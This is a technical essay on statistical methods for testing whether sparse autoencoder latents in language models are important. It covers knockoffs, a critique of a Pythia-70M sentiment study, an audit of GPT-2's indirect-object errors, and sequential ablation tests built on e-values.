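A latent can show a large difference between refused and answered prompts, even when the estimate is unbiased, just because it tends to fire alongside another latent. Suppose latent A separates the two groups with a d of 0.8. Latent B has no connection with refusal except through A, and its activations have a correlation of 0.7 with A's. B then has a d of about 0.54. With 200 prompts per group, that is 5.4 standard errors from zero, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 24,576 tests. If 50 latents correlate with A in this way, a screen will report all 51. Correcting for multiple tests can't remove the extra 50, and their differences will replicate on new prompts, because all 51 really are associated with refusal.

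### The conditional question

Latent A, unlike latent B, has a conditional association with refusal, because it carries information about refusal that the other features lack. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) calls a feature null if it has no conditional association with the outcome, and argues that testing correlated features one at a time measures the wrong kind of association.

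Geneticists often defend one-at-a-time tests by arguing that a follower still points to something important nearby. Candès and colleagues agree that this is useful, but object that it changes the meaning of the false discovery rate. Suppose a screen reports the 51 latents above and three false positives. Only 3 of the 54 reported latents are false, or about 6%, but the 51 latents count as a single source of information about refusal, so 3 of the 4 separate sources reported are false.

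Testing features one at a time can also miss features that matter. Suppose two latents each fire independently on a random half of the prompts, and the model refuses when exactly one fires. Neither latent on its own is associated with refusal, although together they determine it.

A logistic regression on all the features at once can test each one for conditional association, but its p-values are unreliable when there are many features. Candès and colleagues simulated 500 samples with 200 features and found that a null feature had a p-value below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of runs, and below 0.001 in about 2%. They also describe a test that gives valid p-values. It repeatedly redraws one feature's values from that feature's distribution given all the others, and refits the model each time. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 512 latents, each latent would need at least 10,239 refits, or more than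 5 million in total.

### How knockoffs work

Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues introduced, need only one fit and no p-values. The researcher has to know the distribution of the features but doesn't need to know how the outcome depends on them.

The procedure starts by generating a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every feature without looking at the outcomes. The copies have to be exchangeable with the originals, which means that swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. B's copy, for instance, must have the same correlation with A as B has. For normally distributed features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is enough to draw copies $\tilde z$ with the right means and

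$$\text{cov}(z,\tilde z)=\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma & \Sigma-\text{diag}(s)\\ \Sigma-\text{diag}(s) & \Sigma\end{pmatrix}.$$

If every feature has variance 1, the correlation between feature $j$ and its copy is $1-s_j$. A large $s_j$ is better because no model can distinguish a feature from an almost identical copy. The correlations among the features limit how large $s_j$ can be.

Next, the researcher fits one model that predicts the outcome from all the originals and copies together. The usual choice is a lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. If $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its copy, the feature's score is

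$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A large positive score means that the original was much more useful for prediction than its copy.

For a null feature, a positive score is as likely as a negative one. The outcome doesn't help distinguish the original from its copy, so the data would be equally likely with the two swapped, and swapping them turns $W_j$ into $-W_j$. This holds for any set of null features at once, so the signs of their nonzero scores behave like independent coin flips, however strongly the features are correlated.

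The number of scores at or below $-t$ therefore gives a rough upper estimate of how many null features have scores at or above $t$. The knockoff+ rule uses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

and selects every feature with a score of at least $t$. Candès and colleagues show that this controls the false discovery rate at $q$ for any number of samples.

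Suppose 13 latents have scores of 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. With $t=0.9$, six scores are at least 0.9 and none is −0.9 or lower, so the fraction is (1 + 0)/6, or 17%. Every lower cutoff gives at least 22%. The rule selects six latents at $q=0.2$ and none at $q=0.1$.

The numerator is never less than 1, so the rule selects either nothing or at least $1/q$ features, which is 10 at the 10% level and 20 at the 5% level. Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, call this the threshold phenomenon. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 features of which ten had real effects, knockoffs did much better than Benjamini-Hochberg at the 20% level but failed at lower levels. Their calibrated version gives each unselected feature a second test, using whatever part of the permitted error rate the ordinary procedure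 leaves unused. It selects every feature that the ordinary procedure selects, and sometimes more. In a GPT-2 comparison in Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, knockoffs selected none of 89 latents at the 5% level, while a method based on ablation selected six. The minimum of 20 may help explain why knockoffs selected none.

### Sentiment in Pythia-70M

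Enkhbayar used knockoffs to look for SAE latents in layer 3 of the language model Pythia-70M that carry information about sentiment. The data were 4,096 texts from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar made knockoff copies of the 512 most active latents with the formula for normally distributed data, then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 latents and copies.

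At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure selected 129 latents, all with scores of at least 0.158. The 512 scores ranged from −0.445 to 1.553, and 332 were positive. Latent 8905, which was active on 74% of the texts, had the highest score. Latent 26371 had the third-highest score, although it was active on only 5% of them.

The paper doesn't report how many latents had scores of −0.158 or below, but the rule requires that one plus that number, divided by 129, be no more than 0.1, so there were at most 11. If all 512 latents were null, scores of at least 0.158 in magnitude would be split about evenly between positive and negative. If the copies are valid, a split of 129 to 11 or fewer is strong evidence that many of these latents carry information about sentiment.

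Enkhbayar presents several other figures as confirmation, but they are much weaker evidence. The scores of the selected and rejected latents differ by a Cohen's d of 1.79, which Enkhbayar calls "a large and meaningful separation". But the procedure formed the two groups by splitting the scores at 0.158, so they had to differ. Splitting random numbers in the same way gives an even larger d.

| Statistic | Enkhbayar | Pure noise |
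|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d between selected and rejected scores | 1.79 | about 2.7 |
| Mean selected score divided by mean absolute rejected score | 5.40 | about 2.0 |
| Accuracy on the training data with 1,024 columns | 77.4% | about 72% |

In the first two rows, the noise consists of normally distributed scores split into the top quarter and the rest. The d of 1.79 weights the two groups' variances equally. Weighting them by group size, as is usual, gives a d of about 2.3 for the study and 2.5 for the noise. The ratio of 5.40 exceeds its noise value because a few of the selected scores are very large, as expected from real associations. However, the paper describes ratios of 2 to 3 as the usual threshold for a meaningful result, and noise alone reaches 2.

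The last row shows how well an ordinary linear classifier would fit 4,096 random labels, half of them positive, using 1,024 columns of random numbers. Enkhbayar's penalty would lower that figure somewhat. The paper is inconsistent about what the classifier used. According to the main text, it used all the latents and their copies, but according to a figure caption, it used only the selected latents. With 129 columns of random numbers, the figure would be only about 57%, so 77.4% would be more impressive if the classifier used only the selected latents. Testing the classifier on new texts would have avoided the problem of fitting noise.

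The scores don't support the paper's interpretation of the latents with the most negative scores as misleading features that probably capture spurious relationships. Null features get negative scores half the time, and among hundreds of latents a few will score far below zero by chance. A null latent with a score of −0.445 was equally likely to get +0.445, in which case the procedure would have selected it and the paper would have called it genuine.

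The signs of the scores also contradict the claim that the 75% of latents that weren't selected carry no relevant signal. At most 180 scores were negative, so chance should have produced no more than about 180 positive scores among latents without signal. Chance therefore doesn't account for roughly 150 of the 332 positive scores, more than the 129 latents selected.

The random copies add another source of variation. Enkhbayar ran the procedure with a single random seed, and a different seed would produce different copies and probably a somewhat different list. Fixing the seed lets others reproduce the 129 latents exactly, but it doesn't show which of them would be selected again with different copies. Running the procedure with 50 seeds and reporting how often it selects each latent would show this.

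### Copying sparse activations

According to Huang and Janson (2019), in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning*, the original method requires independent samples of the features from a precisely known distribution. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract using a normal distribution in place of the real one, but claims in the introduction a guarantee "making no assumptions about feature independence or normality".

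SAE latents fit a normal distribution poorly. Latent 26371 is exactly zero on about 95% of the texts, whereas a copy with normal noise is practically never exactly zero. The two columns can be told apart by their zeros, so they aren't exchangeable. The signs of null scores may then be skewed towards the originals or the copies, and the 10% rate is no longer guaranteed, even on average. How far the true rate is from 10%, and in which direction, depends on the data.

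Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *When knockoffs fail*, found that Gaussian copies can break error control in common settings, especially when features depend strongly on one another. They propose checking the copies with a classifier. If it can distinguish the original data from a version with some features and their copies swapped, the copies aren't exchangeable. Enkhbayar reports no such check. Blain and colleagues also built copies by predicting each feature from all the others, which restored error control in simulations and in tests based on brain scans. This method may work less well for SAE latents, which have exact zeros that brain scans lack.

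Researchers can check the copies directly by keeping the real activations and simulating the outcome. They pick 50 latents, generate labels that depend only on those, run the whole procedure and calculate the share of selected latents that are not among the 50. If that share averages well above 10% over many repetitions, the copies aren't good enough for these data.

A random sample of 4,096 SST-2 training texts also contains many that overlap, because much of the training data consists of phrases cut from the same sentences. Treating these texts as independent overstates the evidence, as it does with tokens from one prompt. Keeping only one phrase from each sentence would solve this.

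### What the selection means

Enkhbayar's analysis relates latents to SST-2's labels, which describe the texts. It doesn't measure Pythia-70M's behaviour, such as how the model would judge a review. Selecting a latent therefore supports the claim that it carries information about sentiment beyond what the other 511 carry. Selection doesn't show that the latent is part of a "real computational pattern", the abstract's phrase for what researchers want to find. Enkhbayar concedes that the association need not be causal, and Guo and colleagues cite the study as an example of controlling errors without testing the effects of interventions.

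A study could support a stronger conclusion if it tested whether a latent helps to predict the model's own output, and controlled for everything else that the layer passes on at every token, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The layer can influence the output only through the activations it passes on, so a latent that still helps to predict the output must make a difference to it, at least within the range of activations that occur naturally. A study that leaves out 32,256 of 32,768 latents does not meet these conditions, because a selected latent may only be correlated with one of those left out.

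Knockoffs are still promising for screening. They can remove followers such as latent B, which no correction of one-at-a-time p-values can do. They also work with any prediction method. A lasso would miss the two latents that cause a refusal when exactly one fires, but the researcher can compute $W$ from a random forest instead. Candès and colleagues applied knockoffs to genetic data on Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

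Language models also suit the method in one respect, because learning the distribution of the features requires no labels and a researcher can easily run a model on a million unlabelled reviews. Enkhbayar estimated more than 131,000 variances and covariances from the same 4,096 texts used for the test. A larger unlabelled sample of similar texts would give better estimates and make it possible to fit a distribution that allows for exact zeros. Another option is the conditional test in *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026), which gives valid p-values without relying on a known distribution of the features.

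### Splitting and absorption

Any conditional test depends on how the dictionary divides the information. In feature splitting, a larger SAE uses two or more latents to represent something that a smaller one represents with a single latent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures this in SAEs for Gemma models by training classifiers to recognise words that begin with a given letter. Two latents did clearly better than one for L, which indicates a split, but the second latent added almost nothing for N.

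In absorption, a general latent does not fire on certain words because a more specific latent encodes the same information for them. For example, a latent for words beginning with L might not fire on "lion" because the latent for lions also encodes the first letter. *A is for Absorption* reports more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

If splitting produces latents that fire on the same texts, a conditional test may find none of them important. Two exact duplicates are both null, meaning that neither adds information about the outcome once the other features are known. Candès and colleagues give an example with three features, in which the third equals the first minus the second and the outcome depends on the sum of the first two. Any two of the features determine the third, so each is null given the other two. Adding a little noise to the third makes the first two nonnull, but detecting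 them may take an enormous sample. If the other latents predict 99% of the variation in one latent, a linear test needs about 100 times as many prompts as it would if the latents were uncorrelated.

One pair of near-duplicate latents can reduce power for every latent in the study when the copies are the kind Enkhbayar used. These copies use the same $s$ for all latents, and the strongest overlap in the data limits how large $s$ can be. If each latent has variance 1 and two of them have a correlation of 0.99, $s$ can be at most 0.02. Each of the 512 copies then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, which makes the two very hard to tell apart. Candès and colleagues recommend methods that choose a separate $s_j$ for each latent.

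If splitting produces latents that fire on different texts, each keeps some information of its own, but the evidence for each is weaker. Suppose a latent fires on 40 of 200 refused prompts and on none of 200 answered ones. This difference is easily significant after a Bonferroni correction for a whole dictionary. If a larger SAE splits the latent into eight that fire on five of those prompts each, each has a permutation p-value of about 0.06. Testing the latents one at a time would then miss all eight, even though together they carry the same information about refusal as the original.

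Absorption can produce a correct finding that is easy to misread. If the outcome is whether a word begins with L, the latent for lions has a conditional association with it, because the general latent for words beginning with L does not activate on "lion". A researcher who relies on the latent's label might look for a connection between lions and spelling.

A partial remedy is to group latents that overlap heavily and test whether each group carries information that the other groups lack. Knockoffs can do this by swapping whole groups with their copies, and the false discovery rate then refers to groups. Near-duplicates in the same group no longer cancel each other out. Grouping by correlation misses related latents that fire on different texts, so the researcher also has to compare their decoder directions or descriptions. The researcher has to choose the groups without using the outcomes,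 because regrouping until something passes would invalidate the error rate.

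## A worked audit of features linked to GPT-2's errors

Moghadasi and Ghaderi asked which latents behave differently when GPT-2 small makes a mistake. They tested every latent in one dictionary, corrected for the number of tests, measured effect sizes and then ablated the strongest latent. They published their code and data, and reported the results that contradicted their first explanation. The paper gives enough numbers to check most steps by hand.

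### The task and the scoring

The task is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used to study how GPT-2 small works. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 prompts from four sentence templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects. They counted a success if the first word the model generated was exactly the right name. GPT-2 succeeded on 239 prompts and failed on 61, an accuracy of 79.7%.

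They describe this accuracy as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two scores measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and GPT-2 gave the right one the higher probability 99.3% of the time. At that rate, it would make about two errors on 300 prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also calls the model's performance near perfect by this measure.

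Most of the 61 failures are therefore probably prompts on which GPT-2 predicted some other word rather than the wrong name. "The" often follows "the keys to", as in "the keys to the car", which may explain some of them. The published predictions would show whether this is right. The distinction matters because a latent that makes the model confuse two people needs a different explanation from one that makes it expect "the".

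### From 24,576 latents to one

For each prompt, Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded the residual stream at the input to layer 8, ran it through the SAE and averaged each latent's activation over the last three tokens. Using one number per prompt avoids wrongly treating tokens as independent. But if a prompt ends with "gave the keys to", its last three tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so the average includes the object. A latent that detects one object word will therefore appear linked to errors if the model does badly on prompts containing that word.

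They then ran Welch's t-test on every latent, applied Holm's correction to all 24,576 p-values and calculated Cohen's d. After correction, 146 latents were significant, and 105 latents had an absolute d above 0.8. These results support a claim of association, at least for prompts from this generator.

Latent 17,491, labelled "cryptographic keys", ranked first with a d of 2.93 and a t of 11.4. Its mean activation was 10.285 on the failures and 0.182 on the successes. It fired on 42 of the 61 failures and on 3 of the 239 successes.

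### How large the difference is

The paper doesn't give the latent's standard deviations, but its other numbers determine them. The means differ by 10.10. Dividing this by t gives a standard error of 0.886, and dividing it by d gives a pooled standard deviation of 3.45. If $s_1$ is the standard deviation among failures and $s_0$ the one among successes, then

$$\frac{s_1^2}{61}+\frac{s_0^2}{239}=0.886^2,\qquad \frac{60s_1^2+238s_0^2}{298}=3.45^2.$$

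The solution is about 6.9 for the failures and 1.7 for the successes, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the divisor.

| Divisor | Value | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the failures | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Both groups weighted equally | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Pooled, weighted by group size (Cohen's d) | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Standard deviation of the successes | 1.7 | 5.8 |

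*Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, notes that the pooled version assumes the two groups have similar standard deviations. Here one is four times the other. The tutorial also describes Glass's delta, which divides the mean difference by the comparison group's standard deviation alone. Glass's delta is 5.8 with the successes as the comparison group, but nearly all the variation among the successes comes from the three prompts on which the latent fired. Without those three, the divisor would be close to zero and the effect size enormous.

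No divisor suits this latent well, because its activations don't spread around a typical value. If it was inactive on all but the 45 prompts, its activation averaged $10.285\times61/42\approx14.9$ on the 42 failures and $0.182\times239/3\approx14.5$ on the three successes. It behaves like a switch that turns on for the 45 prompts about "the keys".

A simple check is to replace the latent with a variable that is 1 if the prompt contains "the keys" and 0 otherwise. This variable has a d of 2.91 and an AUC of 0.838, compared with 2.93 and 0.839 for the latent. Anyone who can read the prompt therefore learns almost nothing more about failure from the latent.

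### A finding about one word

GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 keys prompts, or 93.3%, and on 19 of the other 255, or 7.5%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran the experiment with five random seeds, including the original, each producing a different set of 300 prompts. The failure rate on keys prompts was never below 75%, which supports the claim that GPT-2 does badly on this task when the object is "the keys". The original sample had the highest failure rate on keys prompts and the lowest overall accuracy. The other four seeds average about 83% on keys prompts, which is a better estimate of the failure rate than 93.3%.

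The evidence is much weaker for any claim about why this word leads to more failures, since the prompts contain only eight objects. Suppose a latent fires on exactly one of them. If we randomly shuffle the eight failure rates among the objects, that object gets the highest rate one time in eight. The p-value for a link between the latent and failure across object words therefore can't be lower than 0.125, no matter how many prompts use each word. Fisher's exact test, which the paper also reports, gives $p=8.8\times10^{-33}$ because it treats the 300 prompts as the independent units. That is appropriate for testing whether GPT-2 fails more often on "the keys" than on these seven alternatives, but it doesn't show that words with a second, technical meaning cause failures.

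The same problem affects latents that fire more on successes. Latent 10,036 averages 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures, and its label concerns giving or offering something to others. Moghadasi and Ghaderi cautiously present it as slight support for the known mechanism behind the task. But the latent would also have these two means if it averaged about 0.5 on keys prompts and 2.8 on all others, and had no other connection with failure.

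The paper repeats the test without the 45 "keys" prompts to see what signal remains. Only five latents are significant, down from 146, and the paper concludes that the remaining signal is real but small. However, removing the prompts also cut the failures from 61 to 19, which made the test far less powerful. The paper sets the degrees of freedom of each t-test to the size of the smaller group minus one, so the t needed to pass Holm's correction rises from about 5.3 to about 6.9. With the same means and standard deviations but only 19 failures, even latent 17,491 would have a t of about 6.4 and would typically miss the cutoff.

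A fair comparison would remove 42 failures and three successes at random, regardless of their objects, then count the latents that are still significant. Repeating this many times would show how much of the drop from 146 to five comes from the smaller sample.

Effect sizes are no more informative in the smaller sample, where the largest d was about 1.40. A latent that fires equally strongly on only two of the 255 prompts has a d of 1.25 if both happen to be failures. This would happen by chance for about one such latent in 190, and the dictionary has thousands of latents that rarely fire.

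### What the ablation rules out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that "the keys" activated a direction for cryptographic keys, which then disrupted the model's choice of name. If so, removing latent 17,491 should improve accuracy. They subtracted the latent's contribution from the residual stream at every token, and accuracy on the 45 keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts, where the latent barely activates, stayed the same, as expected.

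After ablation, two of 45 answers are correct, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 0.5% to 15%. Accuracy with the other objects is 92.5%. The experiment therefore rules out a large recovery from removing this latent at this layer, but it doesn't show whether there is a small benefit.

The scoring also misses some effects. If ablation raised the right name's probability from 5% to 30% while "the" stayed at 40%, the model would still fail every time. Measuring the change in the name's log-probability would reveal this effect and use data from all 45 prompts, instead of only those where the top prediction changes.

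The paper concludes that the latent is not "a sufficient cause" of failure at this layer, but removing a latent tests whether it is necessary. To test sufficiency, the researchers would have to add the latent's direction to prompts about a drink or a book and see whether GPT-2 starts to fail.

The word may also have an effect at layer 8 that survives the ablation, because other latents that respond to "keys" stayed active. According to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom's announcement of these SAEs, the layer-8 dictionary explains 92.57% of the variance in the activations, so subtracting a latent also leaves behind whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The damage may instead happen earlier. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, lists a latent for encryption keys at layer 4 in the same release. Moghadasi and Ghaderi themselves mention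 that several latents or an earlier layer could be responsible.

To narrow this down, the researcher could also run the same sentence with "the ball" in place of "the keys", then copy the whole layer 8 residual stream at "ball" into the position of "keys" in the original prompt. If GPT-2 still failed, there would be little point in searching for the cause among the latents at that token and layer.

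### Raw activations and changing winners

The second control compared how well different inputs predict failure. In five-fold cross-validation, a logistic regression on the 768 raw activations reached an AUC of 0.929, versus 0.927 for the top 100 SAE latents and 0.933 for all 24,576. These results support the claim that the SAE adds no predictive power here.

However, this result is only weak evidence that the latent doesn't cause the failures. The SAE computes its latents from the raw activations, so they can't contain information that the raw activations lack, and a latent that did cause the failures could produce the same result. The comparison may also favour the top 100 latents. The paper describes them as a fixed set ranked by d, and if that ranking used all 300 prompts, the test data influenced which latents were used as inputs.

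The raw activations contain information beyond the presence of the word "keys", which alone gives an AUC of 0.838. If the classifier ranks the keys prompts as the most likely to fail, its overall AUC of 0.929 implies that, among the remaining prompts, it also ranks the failure above the success in about 80% of pairs. This extra information could still be about individual words. The failure rates for the other seven objects range from 0% to 16.2%, and every fold can contain all eight objects, so the classifier can learn which objects go with failure.

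The last control tested whether the same latent ranks first in all five samples. Latent 17,491 ranked first only in the original sample, latent 7,536 in two others, and latents 19,149 and 10,960 in one each. Moghadasi and Ghaderi treat this as evidence that the choice of latent depends on the seed. It does, but the winners are not a random selection, since the other three ranked second, third and fifth in the original sample, with d between 2.78 and 2.90.

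The top-ranked latents probably all mark the same word, "keys". The top ten together predict failure with an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.839 for latent 17,491 alone, so the other nine seem to add nothing. When several latents carry the same information, tiny differences between samples decide which one ranks first. If the latents had been grouped before testing, the group that responds to "keys" would probably have ranked first in all five samples. The seeds changed only the prompts, so this control can't show whether a newly trained SAE would contain the same latents.

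### Testing more objects

The most useful change would be to use many more object words and treat each word as one data point. A study could take 200 words and write ten prompts for each. The original 300 prompts took about ten minutes on a laptop, so these 2,000 would take a little over an hour.

Earlier work on the task also suggests that the choice of object matters. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for choosing the name. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared these heads' output with the full model's. The outputs differed most on prompts in which someone gives a "kiss" or a "necklace", neither of which is among the audit's objects. Their data contained only eight objects, and they suspected that the heads could do very badly on others.

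For each word, the researcher would average the model's score and every latent's activation over the ten prompts, then test for an association by shuffling the scores among the 200 words. The score should be continuous, such as the log-probability of the right name, to avoid ties. A latent that fires on a single word can't get a p-value below 1/200, so it can't pass Holm's correction. To pass, a latent has to fire on at least three words, and if it fires equally on exactly three, they must be the three on which the model scores worst (or best). A significant result would support a claim about a kind of object instead of one word.

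The researcher should choose words that separate the competing explanations. Some could be words with a second, technical meaning, such as "mouse" and "chips", and others could be words that often come before "to the", such as "ticket" and "map". If GPT-2 fails on "ticket" and "map" but not on "mouse" and "chips", the phrase "the keys to the" explains the errors better than cryptography does. The same prompts would also test the classifiers more strictly, because they would have to predict failures on words absent from their training data.

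## Testing importance by changing the feature

Ablating almost any active feature changes a model's output a little, so a test of importance needs an outcome chosen in advance, enough prompts, a correction for the number of features tested, and control features. The ablation in the GPT-2 audit covered only 45 prompts, too few to detect a small effect.

### Pairing each prompt with itself

The researcher runs every prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature ablated, and records the change in the outcome. This pairing removes variation in prompt difficulty from the comparison. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer has a standard deviation of 2 across 200 prompts, and ablation lowers it by 0.1 on average, with the change having a standard deviation of 0.3. A paired test gives t = 4.7, while a test that treats the two sets of runs as independent gives t = 0.5.

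The ablation should change only the feature. If a researcher runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction with one latent left out, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes the output. Guo and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the latent's contribution from the original activations.

For a sparse latent, zero is the natural replacement value because the latent is usually inactive. If its activation is 5 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.05, so mean-ablation would turn it slightly on for the other 99%. For a neuron that is always active, zero may never occur, so the mean is safer.

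The outcome should be in units readers can interpret. A drop of 0.1 in log-probability means the right answer's probability falls by about 10%, for example from 50% to 45%. Accuracy is easier to understand but uses less of the data. If ten of 200 answers change from right to wrong and two change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. The test uses only those 12 answers and gives p = 0.039.

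### Effects too small to matter

Suppose ablating a latent lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. The probability falls by only about 0.2%, but with about 10,000 prompts the effect is significant at the 5% level. Correcting for 89 latents raises the number of prompts needed to only about 30,000. The null hypothesis should therefore be that the average drop is no larger than some minimum, such as 0.1, as in the minimum-effect tests for differences in activation. The researcher then corrects the p-values with Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg (BH).

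The average also depends on how often the latent fires. A latent that fires on 5% of prompts and lowers the log-probability by 1 on each of them has an average effect of 0.05, which is below the minimum. Restricting the test to prompts on which the latent fires gives an average of 1. The first average measures the latent's effect across all prompts and the second measures its effect when it fires, so a report should give both, along with the firing rate. Choosing prompts by activation doesn't bias the test as long as the researcher chooses them without looking at the ablation's effects.

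### Betting on each prompt

Each extra prompt requires one more run for every latent, so checking the results along the way and stopping once they are clear can save many runs. But stopping this way makes ordinary p-values invalid. Checking a t-test ten times at equal intervals and stopping at the first p < 0.05 gives a false positive rate of about 19%.

E-values do allow it. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One way to build it is to bet on the effect of each ablation. Let $X_t$ be the fall in the right answer's probability when the researcher ablates the feature on prompt $t$, which always lies between −1 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the average fall is zero or less. The researcher starts with a capital of 1 and bets a fraction $\lambda$ on each prompt:

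$$E_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_t).$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and falls of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, the factors are 1.2, 0.95 and 1.15, so the capital goes from 1 to 1.2, then 1.14, then 1.31.

If the null hypothesis is true, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, whatever happened on earlier prompts. No stopping rule can make such bets favourable, so the expected capital is at most 1 at any stopping point. The probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, because otherwise someone could stop whenever it reached 20 and average more than 1. This result is called Ville's inequality, and it lets the researcher check the capital after every prompt and stop at any time.

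The researcher can change the bet for each prompt, but only based on earlier prompts. A larger bet gains more when the effect is large and consistent, and loses more when an ablation happens to help the model. To test against a minimum effect $\delta_0$, the researcher replaces $X_t$ with $X_t-\delta_0$. If the direction of the effect is unknown, they can run one series of bets on a fall and another on a rise, then average the two.

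The guarantee has two conditions that are easy to break. Changes in log-probability have no limits, so a researcher has to cap them at values fixed in advance, and the conclusion then applies to the average of the capped changes. Prompts from the same template also can't count as separate bets. If the first three prompts of a template show a fall, the fourth probably will too, even when the average over all templates is zero. Averaging the changes within each template and placing one bet per template solves this.

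### Six findings among 89 latents

With many features, the researcher runs one series of bets for each and applies a version of BH called e-BH. It sorts the $m$ e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$e_{(k)}\ge\frac{m}{kq},$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate. The features with the $k$ largest e-values are the findings. With 89 latents and $q=0.05$, a single finding needs an e-value of $89/0.05=1{,}780$, while six findings need about 297 each.

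Suppose that ablating any one of the six latents lowers the right answer's probability by exactly 0.2 on every prompt. A bet of 0.5 then multiplies that latent's capital by 1.1 each time. The capital passes 297 after 60 prompts, since $1.1^{60}\approx304$, and would take 79 prompts to reach 1,780. Testing all 89 latents on 60 prompts requires 5,340 ablated runs and 60 normal ones.

Real effects vary from prompt to prompt, which slows the growth. If the fall is 0.6 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, the average is still 0.2, but reaching 297 typically takes about 73 prompts. With a minimum effect of 0.1 and a constant fall of 0.2, reaching 297 takes 117 prompts.

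*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) credits Wang and Ramdas with proving that e-BH controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another. If e-BH reports $R$ findings, each has an e-value of at least $m/(Rq)$, so each false finding adds $1/R\le qe_j/m$ to the share of findings that are false. The expected value of $e_j$ is at most 1 for a true null, so summing over all the true nulls shows that the expected share is at most $q$. The proof doesn't require independence, which is useful because the researcher ablates overlapping latents on the same prompts.

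The drawback is lower power. With the varying effects above, a bet of 0.5 typically requires about 95 prompts for a single finding. An ordinary t-test with a Bonferroni correction would typically need about half as many, but the researcher would have to fix the number in advance.

### Was the comparison with knockoffs fair?

Khera presented this approach at a workshop on hypothesis testing at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. In ten runs of a synthetic task with known answers, the method made no false discoveries at the 5% level. On the IOI task, it found six important latents among 89 from GPT-2, while knockoffs with normally distributed copies found none. Khera adds that five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. That is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if we also knew how many of the 83 latents that failed the test have such interpretations,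 because candidates are often chosen for having some connection to the task.

The comparison with knockoffs is weak evidence about which method is better. Suppose exactly six latents carry information and get the six highest scores. Because knockoff+ can't select fewer than 20 features at the 5% level, it could select these six only along with 14 null latents. For that to happen, the 14 null latents with the largest scores in absolute value would all need positive scores, and the chance of that is about 1 in 16,000. If Khera used knockoff+, it was therefore almost certain to select nothing.

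The original knockoff rule leaves out the 1 in the numerator and can select a single feature. If Khera used that version, selecting no features would mean that a synthetic copy had the strongest score or that every score was zero. That would be a real failure, although it could have happened because normally distributed copies fit sparse latents poorly.

The two methods also test different claims. Knockoffs test for conditional association, so they could exclude two duplicate latents that both pass Khera's ablation test. A fairer comparison would use simulated data in which both claims are true of the same latents. It would also set both methods to 20%, because knockoff+ can then select as few as five latents.

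### Confidence intervals that allow early stopping

A test shows that an effect exceeds some value, but readers usually also want to know how large the effect is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same kind of bets to build confidence intervals. For each possible average $m$, the method bets that the true average differs from $m$. The 95% interval contains every $m$ for which the capital is still below 20. The intervals remain valid even if the researcher checks them after every run.

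The quantity estimated is the average of a bounded score over a stated set of prompts and a stated set of interventions. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, Asiaee used activation patching. The researcher runs a corrupted prompt but copies the activations of chosen attention heads from a clean one. If $g$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, the recovery is

$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

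with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

Asiaee tested five sets of 3 to 13 heads and found average recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972. With 13 heads, it took 102 runs to establish that the average was at least 0.90, and 357 to establish that it was at least 0.95. With only the three heads that copy the name into the output, it took 110 and 840 runs to establish the same minimums, so the other ten heads add very little by this measure.

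The paper says that betting intervals need 10 to 30 times fewer runs than Hoeffding intervals, whose width depends only on the number of runs and the range of possible scores. With 2,000 runs, the Hoeffding interval extends 0.070 to each side of the estimate and the betting interval about 0.005. The reduction is large here because nearly all the scores are close to 1. It would be smaller for a feature with a large effect on some prompts and none on others.

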